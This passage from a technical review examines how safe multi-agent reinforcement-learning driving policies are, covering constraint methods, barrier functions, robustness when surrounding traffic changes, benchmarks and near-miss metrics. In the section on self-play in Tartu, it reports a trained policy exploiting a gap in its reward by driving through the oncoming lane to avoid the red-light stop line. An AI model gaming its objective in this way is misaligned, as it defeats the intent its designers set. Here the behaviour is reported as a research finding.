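*J*_c is the measured cost and η is a step size. Suppose the cost is the crash rate, the limit is 5 per cent and η is 10. If the vehicles crash in 15 per cent of drives, λ rises by 1. If they later crash in only 3 per cent, it falls by 0.2. The method therefore penalises collisions and adjusts the penalty automatically.

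This can go wrong because the policy and the weight λ keep changing in response to each other. λ may keep rising until the vehicles hardly move, then fall until they crash again. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) list unstable training, slow convergence and sensitivity to settings among the problems of such methods.

Even if training works perfectly, it only keeps the average crash rate within the limit. A policy that crashes in one drive out of twenty satisfies a limit of 5 per cent.

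### Assigning responsibility for avoidable risk

CARGO, Teng and colleagues' method for merging, combines a collision cost with a time-to-collision (TTC) cost. The TTC cost is inversely proportional to TTC and covers the nearest vehicles ahead and behind. A slow vehicle therefore accumulates cost whenever faster traffic approaches from behind, which would discourage iPLAN's slow driving.

The vehicle in danger isn't always the one that caused it. If a vehicle merges too tightly and the one behind has to brake hard, both have a short TTC, but only the first could easily have avoided it. CARGO estimates how much risk each vehicle could have avoided:

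1. For each action a vehicle could have taken, a generative model produces eight possible futures for that vehicle and the other controlled vehicles, each five steps or one second long.
2. A second network estimates the cost of each future. The average of the two worst is the action's tail risk.
3. CARGO constructs a safer version of the current policy by multiplying the probability of each action by *e*^(−risk) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
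4. The vehicle is responsible for the amount by which the risk of its actual action exceeds the average risk of the safer policy. If the difference is negative, its responsibility is zero.

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to merge now, with a risk of 2, or to wait, with a risk of 1. The safer policy merges 27 per cent of the time and has an average risk of 1.27. If the vehicle merges, it is responsible for the 0.73 by which its risk exceeds that average. If it waits, it is responsible for no risk. CARGO also weights the risk to other vehicles by how strongly this vehicle seems to influence them.

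The training update then has two stages. CARGO first looks for a policy close to the old one with a higher reward, and estimates each vehicle's cost under it. The limit is 75, but CARGO accepts the new policy only if every estimate is at most 65, which leaves room for errors. Otherwise it looks for the nearest policy that meets the cost limits and reduces risk by a required amount, which is larger for the more responsible vehicles. If it can't find one, it relaxes the required reductions step by step and then drops them. If that fails too, it keeps the old policy.

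A cost of 75 doesn't correspond to a particular crash rate, because it combines collisions with short times to collision. Only controlled vehicles have costs, so a merge that caused one human driver to hit another might not increase the cost at all.

Teng and colleagues removed parts of CARGO to measure what each contributes. These are the results in dense traffic, with 300 drives per row.

| Version | Success (%) | Crash (%) | Speed (m/s) |
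|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARGO | 31.00 | 4.67 | 21.97 |
| Equal responsibility for all | 13.00 | 6.67 | 13.90 |
| No responsibility or safety correction | 11.00 | 14.33 | 17.44 |
| No reward for helping others | 2.33 | 19.33 | 20.49 |
| MAPPO | 12.33 | 11.00 | 18.69 |

The safety correction cuts the crash rate from 14.33 to 6.67 per cent even when every vehicle is assigned the same share of responsibility, but the traffic slows by 3.5 m/s. Assigning responsibility individually restores the speed and more than doubles the success rate. The crash rate also falls from 6.67 to 4.67 per cent, but that is a difference of only six drives, so the effect on crashes is uncertain.

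CARGO gives a vehicle extra reward when its action makes another vehicle more likely to do something useful for the team, such as opening a gap. This reward is separate from the cost limit, and removing it hurts performance more than removing any other part. The crash rate becomes four times as high, even with the limit in place. Limiting danger doesn't teach vehicles how to cooperate, and merging safely in dense traffic is hard without cooperation.

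Teng and colleagues also tested two established methods in place of CARGO's correction, but only in light traffic. These were the Lagrangian method and PCPO, which projects each updated policy back into the permitted range. The last row shows results from their other tests, with no safety correction.

| Correction | Success (%) | Crash (%) | Steps with TTC below the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
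| CARGO's own | 88.00 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| PCPO | 56.67 | 16.67 | 1.72 |
| Lagrangian | 30.33 | 22.67 | 14.36 |
| None | 86.00 | 7.67 | 1.65 |

Both established methods produced more crashes than having no correction. This is odd, because a limit that was too generous to matter should have left the results roughly unchanged. With the Lagrangian method, the vehicles also spent nearly nine times as many steps below the TTC threshold. Most likely, training became unstable or the settings were poor. The comparison shows that CARGO's correction worked better in this setup, but it isn't good evidence against constrained learning in general.

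Among other conditions, CARGO's guarantee requires that the estimated cost plus an allowance of 5 is never below the true cost, for any policy the update might select. Teng and colleagues chose the allowance by experiment and say that this doesn't prove the condition holds. Their tests cover only merging, with at most ten vehicles, and the simulated human drivers differ only by 5 per cent random noise, not by driving style.

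The constraint also applies only to expected costs in the training traffic. After training, the vehicles drive without the risk models, so nothing checks an individual merge when a driver behaves unexpectedly.

### Staying inside a safe set

A control barrier function sets a limit that must hold at every moment. The designer chooses a function *h* of the situation that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The vehicle may then use only controls that satisfy

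$$\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves it.

For example, suppose a vehicle should keep a time gap of at least 1.5 seconds, so *h* is the gap in metres minus 1.5 times its speed, and α(*h*) is 0.5*h*. The vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. At a gap of 50 metres, *h* is 12.5, and the vehicle may still accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². At 40 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 37.5 metres, where *h* is zero, it has to brake at 3.3 m/s² or more, which is just enough to keep the time gap from shrinking.

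Ahmad and colleagues combine barrier functions with multi-agent learning on two levels. On the upper level, each vehicle's policy chooses a skill: cruise, speed up, slow down, or change lanes left or right. On the lower level, a small optimisation problem finds the steering and acceleration that best carry out the skill while meeting the barrier conditions for nearby vehicles and the edge of the road. Learning adjusts the parameters of this problem, such as how early the vehicle starts to respond.

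The system was tested in MetaDrive with 15 to 40 vehicles, depending on the location. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination. Failures include crashing and leaving the road, and some vehicles get stuck and run out of time. The table also shows results with skills chosen at random, and with the lower level replaced by a conventional controller without barrier functions.

| Place | Full system (% success) | Random skills (% success) | No barrier functions (% success) |
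|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99 | 94 | 0 |
| Intersection | 97 | 86 | 14 |
| Roundabout | 99 | 68 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 99 | 65 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 99 | 91 | 0 |

The column with random skills comes close to the experiment missing from Mu and colleagues' study. At the merge and the tollgate, vehicles that choose skills at random succeed more than 90% of the time, so most of the safety there comes from the lower level. At the roundabout and the bottleneck, learning to choose skills raises the success rate by over 30 percentage points. It also saves time; at the bottleneck, the average time divided by the success rate was 923 steps with random skills and 241 with learned ones.

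Ahmad and colleagues also raised the penalties for unsafe driving in four methods without barrier functions, but this did not reliably help. At the bottleneck, independent PPO succeeded 9 per cent of the time with the original penalties, 58 per cent with penalties five times as large, and 18 per cent with penalties ten times as large. CoPo was the best of the four methods with the original penalties, but its success rate fell from 75 per cent to 72 and then 66 per cent as the penalties grew. None of the four came close to 99 per cent.

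The size of the gap is less certain. In the COIN experiments, only 11.1 per cent of independent PPO vehicles collided with another vehicle at a MetaDrive bottleneck. The two studies define their scores differently and may have used different traffic, but the other study's 9 per cent success rate suggests that its baseline was poorly trained.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that their vehicles are safe if the barrier conditions hold throughout, yet a few vehicles still fail. One likely reason is that the lower level uses a simplified model of the car, while the simulator uses a more detailed physics engine. The proof also assumes that some available control always meets the conditions, and that each condition holds when it first applies.

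Human drivers can easily break the last assumption. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead of the vehicle in the example above. *h* drops to −22.5, and to satisfy the formula, the vehicle would have to brake at 10.8 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The cut-in has put the vehicle outside the safe set, so the proof no longer applies. Every vehicle in the MetaDrive tests was controlled and had to meet its own barrier conditions before moving over, a restriction that human drivers do not have.

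### When the driver behind brakes late

The safety of a lane change depends partly on the driver who has to make room for it. When a controlled vehicle at 22 m/s moves in front of one of iPLAN's aggressive drivers at 38 m/s, that driver needs a 14-metre gap even when braking immediately at 9 m/s². Each second of delay adds 16 metres.

The table shows how the three action filters apply to this case. For Chen and colleagues' supervisor, we assumed a 1.6-second lookahead and immediate full braking by the driver. For Yan and colleagues' formula, we assumed a reaction time of one second.

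| Filter | Shortest gap it accepts (m) | Longest delay before braking without a crash (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' supervisor | About 14, plus a clearance | Close to 0 |
| Mu and colleagues' TTC check | 40 | 1.6 |
| Yan and colleagues' safe distance | 91 | 4.8 |

A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds would hit the vehicle in the first two cases. With a 14-metre gap, the impact comes before the driver starts braking, at the full closing speed of 16 m/s. With a 40-metre gap, it comes at about 11 m/s. The 91-metre gap leaves ample room because the formula allows for the controlled vehicle making an emergency stop.

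An ordinary IDM driver reacts instantly, so in simulation the shortest of these gaps can look as safe as the longest. Mu and colleagues give their drivers a 0.8-second reaction delay, which makes their test more demanding in this respect.

The longest gap has a drawback too. Vehicles on iPLAN's highway observe only 100 metres in each direction, so one that needed 91 metres of clear road behind it would have to turn down many lane changes that an attentive driver could easily accommodate. It might never merge from a ramp in dense traffic.

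## Do the policies stay safe when the other drivers change?

A trained policy may encounter a new mix of familiar driving styles, denser traffic, or drivers who behave in ways that never occurred in training. To test how it handles any of these changes, a researcher has to freeze the policy and run it in the changed traffic.

Wu and colleagues tested each policy only in the kind of traffic it had trained in, mild or chaotic. QMIX's success rate fell from 67.50 per cent in mild traffic to 19.69 per cent in chaotic traffic, which means that it learned worse there. These results don't show how a policy trained in mild traffic would perform in chaotic traffic.

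The effect of changing the mix of drivers should be the easiest to predict. Suppose a policy crashes in 1 per cent of its encounters with normal and conservative drivers, and in 5 per cent with aggressive drivers. Chaotic traffic has three times as many aggressive drivers as mild traffic, so the average risk per encounter would rise from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. The actual risk could be higher, because aggressive drivers also make the normal drivers around them brake and change lanes.

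### More vehicles on the same road

iPLAN's test at twice the density isn't a transfer test either, since the vehicles seem to have trained at that density too. In one-seed tests of 32 drives, iPLAN's success rate was 64.38 per cent at normal density and 50.63 per cent at twice the density, while MAPPO's was 26.88 and 18.13 per cent. Both methods therefore did worse in dense traffic even after practising in it, and iPLAN kept its lead.

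Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also retrained the vehicles for every setting. The simulated network has 14 city junctions, only some of which have traffic lights. At junctions without lights, controlled vehicles learn when to go and stop. Everywhere else they follow IDM, as the human drivers do. The collision rate is the share of vehicles that collide at least once.

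Fan tested 20 combinations of junction layout and share of controlled vehicles. On average, 1.51 per cent of vehicles collided when the network had 7,897 vehicles, and 1.13 per cent when it had 5,911. Removing a quarter of the vehicles cut each remaining vehicle's risk by about a quarter. However, the collision rate rose in seven of the 20 combinations. Fan mentions no repeated runs, so differences between training runs could explain these increases.

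The share of controlled vehicles and the number of junctions under the vehicles' own control made a larger difference. At the higher traffic volume, the average collision rate fell from 2.18 to 0.78 per cent as the share of controlled vehicles rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The rate was 2.52 per cent with four junctions under the vehicles' own control and 0.93 per cent with twelve. Replacing all left turns with straight movements lowered the overall average from 1.51 to 1.25 per cent, a smaller effect than removing vehicles.

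Ahmad and colleagues trained vehicles with barrier functions at one traffic density, then tested them at lower and higher densities. The success rate stayed about the same, and drives took longer in denser traffic. But every vehicle in those tests had the same safety layer, so the results don't show whether the policies stay safe around vehicles without it.

Traffic density may matter most when something else is already going wrong, because a vehicle with plenty of room can recover from an error that would cause a crash in a tight gap. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an adversary disturbs the vehicle while it drives. When the disturbances were small, none of the methods did noticeably worse in the denser of two traffic settings. With larger disturbances, PPO and two other standard algorithms succeeded less often in the denser setting. As the disturbances grew further,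 the success rate of another method, FNI, also fell in the denser setting, from around 80 per cent to below 10 per cent.

### How a policy comes to rely on its traffic

Suppose a controlled vehicle at 22 m/s can move into a lane 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. In training, the driver behind always brakes immediately at 5 m/s² and closes only 6.4 metres of the gap before matching the slower speed. Changing lanes therefore never causes a crash, and it earns one more point of reward than waiting, so the policy learns to do it. If the driver behind doesn't brake, the cars collide after 1.25 seconds. The policy hasn't learned to avoid this because it never happened in training.

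Adding a few drivers who don't brake to the training traffic may not help. If a lane change gains one point of reward and a crash loses 40 points of future reward, cutting in still earns more on average as long as fewer than one driver in 40 fails to brake. A policy trained with one such driver in 100 will therefore keep cutting in. On a road where one driver in five doesn't brake, one in five of these lane changes would end in a crash. Unless the vehicle can recognise these drivers beforehand, the training traffic must include enough of them to make cutting in earn less than staying in lane.

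An early experiment found this kind of reliance. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained four controlled vehicles to help a human-driven vehicle merge onto a highway or leave it. The 18 simulated human drivers were all aggressive, all moderate, all conservative or an equal mix of the three. The researchers then tested each trained policy in all eight combinations of task and traffic, using a score weighted two-thirds on crashes and one-third on lost distance.

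Policies generally did best in the traffic they had trained in. The worst results came from policies that had trained among conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these policies had learned to rely on human drivers to make room, which aggressive drivers don't do. Policies trained among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best to other traffic. However, all the human drivers were simulated with the same formulas, IDM and MOBIL, and differed only in their settings.

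### Testing one policy in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, go further with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that varies how the surrounding vehicles make decisions. Its scenes come from real traffic recorded by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. A thousand scenes involve a lot of interaction, such as merges and turns across traffic, and another thousand are a random sample. In each scene, a planner (the driving program under test) controls one vehicle, and one of eight traffic models controls the others.

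Three of the traffic models are driving styles that come from a single neural network. During training, the network drives every vehicle in a scene, and each vehicle receives its own randomly drawn reward weights as part of its observation. The network thus learns how to drive under many different rewards. Fixing the weights after training produces a particular style:

| Reward setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
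|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty at a standstill | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Collision penalty at 15 m/s | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight of the penalty for harsh driving | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Highest speed at which arrival counts (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |

The collision penalty grows with speed, which narrows the relative gap between the driving styles. At a standstill, the normal driver's penalty is 15 times the aggressive driver's, but at 15 m/s it is less than three times as large.

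A fourth kind of traffic mixes these styles. The other kinds are IDM, SMART (a network that imitates recorded drivers), replayed recordings of the original vehicles, and copies of a PPO policy trained purely by self-play. IDM, SMART and the PPO policy also serve as planners, as do PDM (which compares 15 versions of IDM and follows the best one) and a hybrid of PDM and PPO.

The self-play planner's results depended heavily on its company. The table lists collisions that were its own fault under the benchmark's rules.

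| Surrounding traffic | Collisions, interactive scenes (%) | Reached goal, interactive scenes (%) | Collisions, random scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5 | 96.9 | 0.3 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 96.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixed styles | 3.1 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 88.8 | 1.0 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 80.2 | 1.4 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 81.5 | 1.7 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 76.0 | 2.1 |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2 | 63.7 | 9.5 |

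In the interactive scenes, the planner caused five collisions when driving among copies of itself and 40 among IDM drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at intervals over 100 billion training steps, and its collision rate among IDM drivers stayed roughly ten times as high as among its copies. The gap was even wider for a policy trained with a more detailed reward.

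Surprisingly, cautious traffic was more dangerous than aggressive traffic. A likely reason is that the self-play planner's reward, which covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, is closest to the aggressive driver's. Aggressive traffic may also be easier for any planner, because the simulator removes vehicles when they arrive, crash or leave the road, and fast drivers clear the scene sooner. PDM, which doesn't learn from traffic, also had its fewest collisions among aggressive drivers (0.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent among cautious ones). But the self-play planner's rate differed more than sixfold between the same two styles, so familiarity with the driving style probably matters too.

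The 21.2 per cent for replayed recordings overstates the danger, because a replayed car can't brake when a vehicle moves in ahead of it, as most drivers would. The benchmark doesn't count a collision against the planner if its vehicle was stationary or was hit from behind, unless it was changing lanes.

The fault rules also favour planners that hardly move. Among IDM drivers, PDM caused collisions in 1.7 per cent of interactive scenes but reached its goal in only 24.8 per cent. Measured by collisions per 100 completed drives, the self-play planner did better than PDM in IDM traffic (5.0 against 6.9) but worse with replayed recordings (33 against 15). It is also far less safe among other kinds of driver than among copies of itself.

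Qiu and colleagues trained PHASE on 22 American highway maps, and its 96.3 per cent success rate on German highways shows that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads. But PHASE seems to have driven the surrounding vehicles in that test too, so the result probably doesn't show whether the policy can handle unfamiliar drivers.

### Training among more varied drivers

One remedy is to vary the drivers during training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, did this on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use such a policy on real streets. Up to 32 vehicles at a time share one network, and each vehicle draws its own reward weights. The collision penalty is

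$$R=-C\,(1+0.1\,v)$$

where *v* is the vehicle's speed in m/s and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a driver with *C* = 1 loses 2 points in a collision, while one with *C* = 0.05 loses 0.1. Reaching the next waypoint earns 0.25, so the second driver would accept a collision to get there. A collision also ends the drive only if *C* is at least 0.5.

Vehicles with different weights drove differently. Pairs of careless drivers, those with a *C* below 0.1, made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. Nearly half of all collisions involved at least one careless driver. If vehicles meet at random, a pair with at least one careless driver collides at least four times as often as a pair with none. Some of that difference may come from repeat collisions, since careless drivers carry on after a crash. When one driver was careless, the other's weight made little difference,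 so a careful vehicle had limited ability to protect itself.

The policy learned several good habits without being specifically rewarded for them. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 test scenes. In 63 scenes where two vehicles would have met at a junction, none collided. But in 59 per cent of those scenes, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, even though the main road had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one scene. This convention worked among the trained vehicles, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to stop.

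The policy also exploited a gap in its reward. The penalty for running a red light applied only when the vehicle crossed the stop line, which covered only the lanes entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the vehicle avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. In the CARLA simulator, when the policy overtook a car and met an oncoming vehicle, the two sometimes stopped and neither made room.

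Sisask and colleagues report that their policy fails partly because it relies too much on other vehicles cooperating. Varying the rewards may not remove this reliance, because all the drivers still share one network. Their penalties for crashing differ, but they still learn from one another how to give way. Drivers from separate training runs, or drivers controlled by entirely different models, would provide a different kind of variety.

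Adding such drivers may not help either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained only with replayed and IDM vehicles to policies that also trained with up to ten copies of themselves. The copies brought no consistent advantage, even though the policies trained with them received twice as many updates.

Varied training can also leave a policy too hesitant. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that a self-play policy that already drives well fails mainly by running out of time, because it keeps giving way or gets stuck in a deadlock. Their starting policy had trained for 100 billion steps with random reward weights. CounterPlay takes a failed drive, returns to an earlier moment and tries again in styles from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road as a result and the same style succeeds again with fresh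 randomness. The policy then learns to imitate that attempt in its normal style.

This improved the policy's BehaviorBench scores in all eight kinds of traffic, using 1 per cent of the original training budget. Wei and colleagues report that neither more self-play nor a more aggressive style achieved the same balance between safety and finished drives. Some of the hesitation therefore seems to be correctable and unnecessary for safety.

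### Training against the worst driver

Another remedy is to train against a driver that tries to cause crashes. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) did this in highway-env in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a vehicle with PPO among rule-based drivers, froze its policy, trained an adversary against it, and then trained a new policy among such adversaries.

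The adversary earns 1 point if only the learning vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, and 0 if neither crashes. It loses 1 point if it crashes alone. So when the adversary can't trick the learning vehicle into crashing by itself, it still gains by ramming it. An adversary like this is good for finding weaknesses, but few human drivers behave this way.

The original policy earned less reward among the adversaries than among rule-based drivers, so its performance did not fully transfer to them. Over 100 simulations, the new policy earned more reward and survived longer than the original. But it had trained with the same adversaries, so these results don't show that it can handle a different dangerous driver. Srinivasan and colleagues report rewards and survival times, not crash rates.

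Preparing for the worst case can make a vehicle extremely cautious. In the earlier lane-change example, suppose the controlled vehicle accelerates from 22 to 30 m/s at 3 m/s² after moving over. It needs a gap of about 11 metres if the driver behind holds a steady 30 m/s. If that driver accelerates equally hard, the cars keep closing at 8 m/s, and even a 50-metre gap disappears in about six seconds. A policy designed to guard against this from every driver would almost never change lanes in front of another car. Limiting what the adversary may do would make the policy less cautious, but someone has to decide which behaviour is plausible.

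### Staying close to human driving

Recorded driving is one source of plausible behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a network to imitate a small set of recordings. They then train a second policy by self-play, and penalise it for straying from the imitator:

$$L=L_{PPO}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\tau\,\Vert\,\pi)\right]$$

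*L* is the quantity that training minimises, τ is the imitator and π is the policy. *D*_KL measures how far the action probabilities of τ and π differ, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The researchers tested the policies among replayed recordings in 10,000 new scenes:

| Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions (%) | All collisions (%) | Left the road (%) |
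|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Using thirty minutes of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But the policy left the road more than twice as often, so the combined failure rate fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. Ten minutes of recordings brought no overall improvement. The vehicles still covered nearly the whole route. In one example, the policy that used recordings waits for other vehicles to pass, while the policy without them squeezes through narrow gaps.

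The recordings come only from Waymo's test vehicle in each scene, which may drive more carefully than the average person. The replayed cars also can't react, so the test shows whether a policy fits in with the paths people took, but not how people would respond to it.

The 2.1 per cent collision rate without recordings is also hard to reconcile with BehaviorBench, where a self-play policy with a similar reward caused collisions in 9.5 per cent of random scenes with replayed traffic. Both studies use the same simulator and collection of recordings, but they may differ in which vehicle the policy replaces and how they assign fault, so a collision rate from one can't serve as a baseline for the other.

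### Combining a learned policy with rules

Distelzweig and colleagues' remedy is a hybrid planner that uses PDM as long as at least one of PDM's 15 plans looks acceptable. Otherwise, it simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second and chooses the best. In interactive scenes among IDM drivers, this cut at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent, but it also lowered the share of scenes in which the vehicle reached its goal from 80.2 to 66.7 per cent.

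Among cautious drivers, collisions fell from 5.9 to 1.7 per cent, but arrivals also fell, from 76.0 to 67.2 per cent. With replayed recordings, the planner still caused collisions in 14.6 per cent of scenes. The self-play policy was already fairly safe among aggressive drivers. The hybrid reduced collisions there from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent, but it left the road in 2.8 per cent of scenes, up from 0.3.

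## Which safety measures say something about real roads?

All the collision rates so far come from simulators. On real roads, crashes are so rare that it can take years of records to show which of two junctions is more dangerous. Traffic engineers therefore also count near misses, which happen far more often but are useful only if they predict crashes.

### Three measures of a cut-in

Three common near-miss measures are time to collision (TTC), required deceleration and post-encroachment time (PET). For a driver who is closing at a speed of Δ*v* on a vehicle *s* metres ahead, they are

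$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{s}{\Delta v},\qquad b_{req}=\frac{\Delta v^{2}}{2s},\qquad \mathrm{PET}=t_{arrive}-t_{leave}$$

The required deceleration is the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the vehicle ahead kept its speed. PET is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot on the road and the other arriving there.

Suppose a controlled vehicle at 22 m/s changes lanes in front of another driver, who doesn't brake at first. The table compares three versions of this cut-in.

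| Speed of driver behind (m/s) | Gap (m) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) | PET (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 32 | 2 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 22 | 4 | Infinite | 0 | 0.18 |

According to TTC, the cut-ins in front of the drivers at 38 and 24 m/s are equally dangerous, and the one in front of the driver at 22 m/s is harmless. The driver at 38 m/s is in by far the most danger according to required deceleration, but in the least danger according to PET.

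Required deceleration and PET both reflect real risks on the road. If the driver at 38 m/s looks away for one second, the required deceleration doubles to 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. For the driver at 24 m/s, it rises only to 1 m/s². But a driver four metres behind is safe only while the controlled vehicle doesn't brake. If that vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and the driver at 22 m/s takes a second to react, even braking at 8 m/s² won't prevent a collision.

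### What a drive's lowest TTC misses

Summarising a whole drive by its lowest TTC can miss serious dangers, because the formula covers only the gap along the lane and assumes that both vehicles keep their speed.

A car alongside at the same speed has an infinite TTC. If it is 1.5 metres away and starts to move over at 1 m/s, the two cars will touch in 1.5 seconds, but the TTC stays infinite because the gap along the lane isn't closing. A two-dimensional version of TTC solves part of this problem. It is the distance between the outlines of the two cars in the direction of their relative motion, divided by their relative speed. This version is still infinite until the car starts to move over, when it becomes 1.5 seconds.

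Acceleration causes a different error. Suppose a driver is 20 metres behind a controlled vehicle at the same speed, and starts accelerating at 6 m/s², like one of iPLAN's aggressive drivers. The TTC is infinite at first, although the driver would hit the vehicle in 2.6 seconds if they kept accelerating. One second later the TTC is 2.8 seconds, but the collision would be 1.6 seconds away. If the driver changes lanes at that moment, the lowest recorded TTC is 2.8 seconds, which makes the near miss look much milder than it was.

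The lowest TTC also tends to fall as drives get longer, because there are more chances for a close encounter. Averaging it over many drives mixes near misses with crashes, since every crash has a TTC of zero. The share of time spent below a TTC threshold, which Teng and colleagues report for CARGO, depends less on drive length.

### Do near misses predict crash counts?

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether simulated near misses predict the crashes police recorded at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated five hours of rush-hour traffic at each junction, once with rule-based drivers and once with learned ones. The rule-based drivers followed the 1974 Wiedemann car-following model at its default settings. The learned drivers used a neural network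 trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic.

To get from near misses to crashes, the researchers used extreme value theory. This method fits a curve to the most severe near misses and extends it to a TTC of zero, where the vehicles touch. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) describes it as a major step forward for traffic safety research, because it replaces ad hoc thresholds with ones that come from data. The probability that a severe near miss is a crash is

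$$R=\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here *u* is the TTC below which a near miss counts as severe, σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe, and ξ sets the shape of the curve's tail. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a finite point, and if that point comes before a TTC of zero, the method predicts no crashes.

With learned drivers, the predictions fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions. Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results. When they pooled the five hours and fitted one curve, the predictions fell within the interval at only three. At one of the other two, the curve ended at a TTC of about 0.2 seconds and predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two in three years.

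With rule-based drivers, every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid. The researchers repeated the test with IDM at its default settings, and the predictions were no better.

This test was easy to pass. The five junctions had only 17 crashes in three years, so the confidence intervals are very wide. For a junction with one crash per year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. A guess of 1.5 crashes per year for every junction would also have been right all five times. However, the learned drivers produced the highest prediction for the junction with the most crashes, which a constant guess can't do. The evidence for near misses as a safety measure is encouraging but limited.

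The learned drivers also crashed in the simulation, but these crashes were useless for predicting real ones. Some junctions had no simulated crashes, while another had 27 in five hours, or about 47,000 per year, compared with fewer than three per year in reality. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network never learned how people crash because its training data contained hardly any crashes.

The background drivers on iPLAN's highway also follow IDM, with settings that nobody fitted to a particular road, so their near misses are unlikely to predict real crashes. Calibration might help, since earlier studies got valid predictions from rule-based drivers after fitting them to recordings of the same junctions. The Leeds results may not apply to highways, because the learned drivers rarely exceeded 10 m/s.

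### How hard, whose fault and how far

Crash counts don't measure severity. Researchers can measure it by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. If two cars of equal mass collide and stay together, the delta-V of each is half the closing speed. A controlled vehicle hit this way at a closing speed of 16 m/s has a delta-V of 8 m/s. At 2 m/s, its delta-V is 1 m/s, and the cars absorb 1/64 as much energy.

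Many real collisions are very light. On its safety data page, Waymo estimates that delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, was below 1 mile per hour in 41 per cent of the collisions it reported to the US road safety regulator for its driverless vehicles.

Towing is a poor substitute for delta-V as a measure of crash severity. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Operators tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is minor.

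A vehicle that rarely has minor crashes may not be as good at avoiding serious ones. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found that single-vehicle crashes, collisions with oncoming traffic, and collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of all crashes. iPLAN's highway has no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so its crash count leaves out some of these deadlier types.

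A crash count, like iPLAN's collision penalty, also does not account for who was responsible. Jang compared how often driverless vehicles on real roads rear-ended another vehicle with how often another vehicle rear-ended them. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to being struck is 1 for human drivers as a group. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times they were struck.

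This ratio could make a vehicle that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because such a vehicle would be struck more often without striking others any less often. Jang sees no sign of this in the data, since 52 per cent of the driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65 per cent of human-driven ones. But a vehicle that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, so these figures don't rule out the problem.

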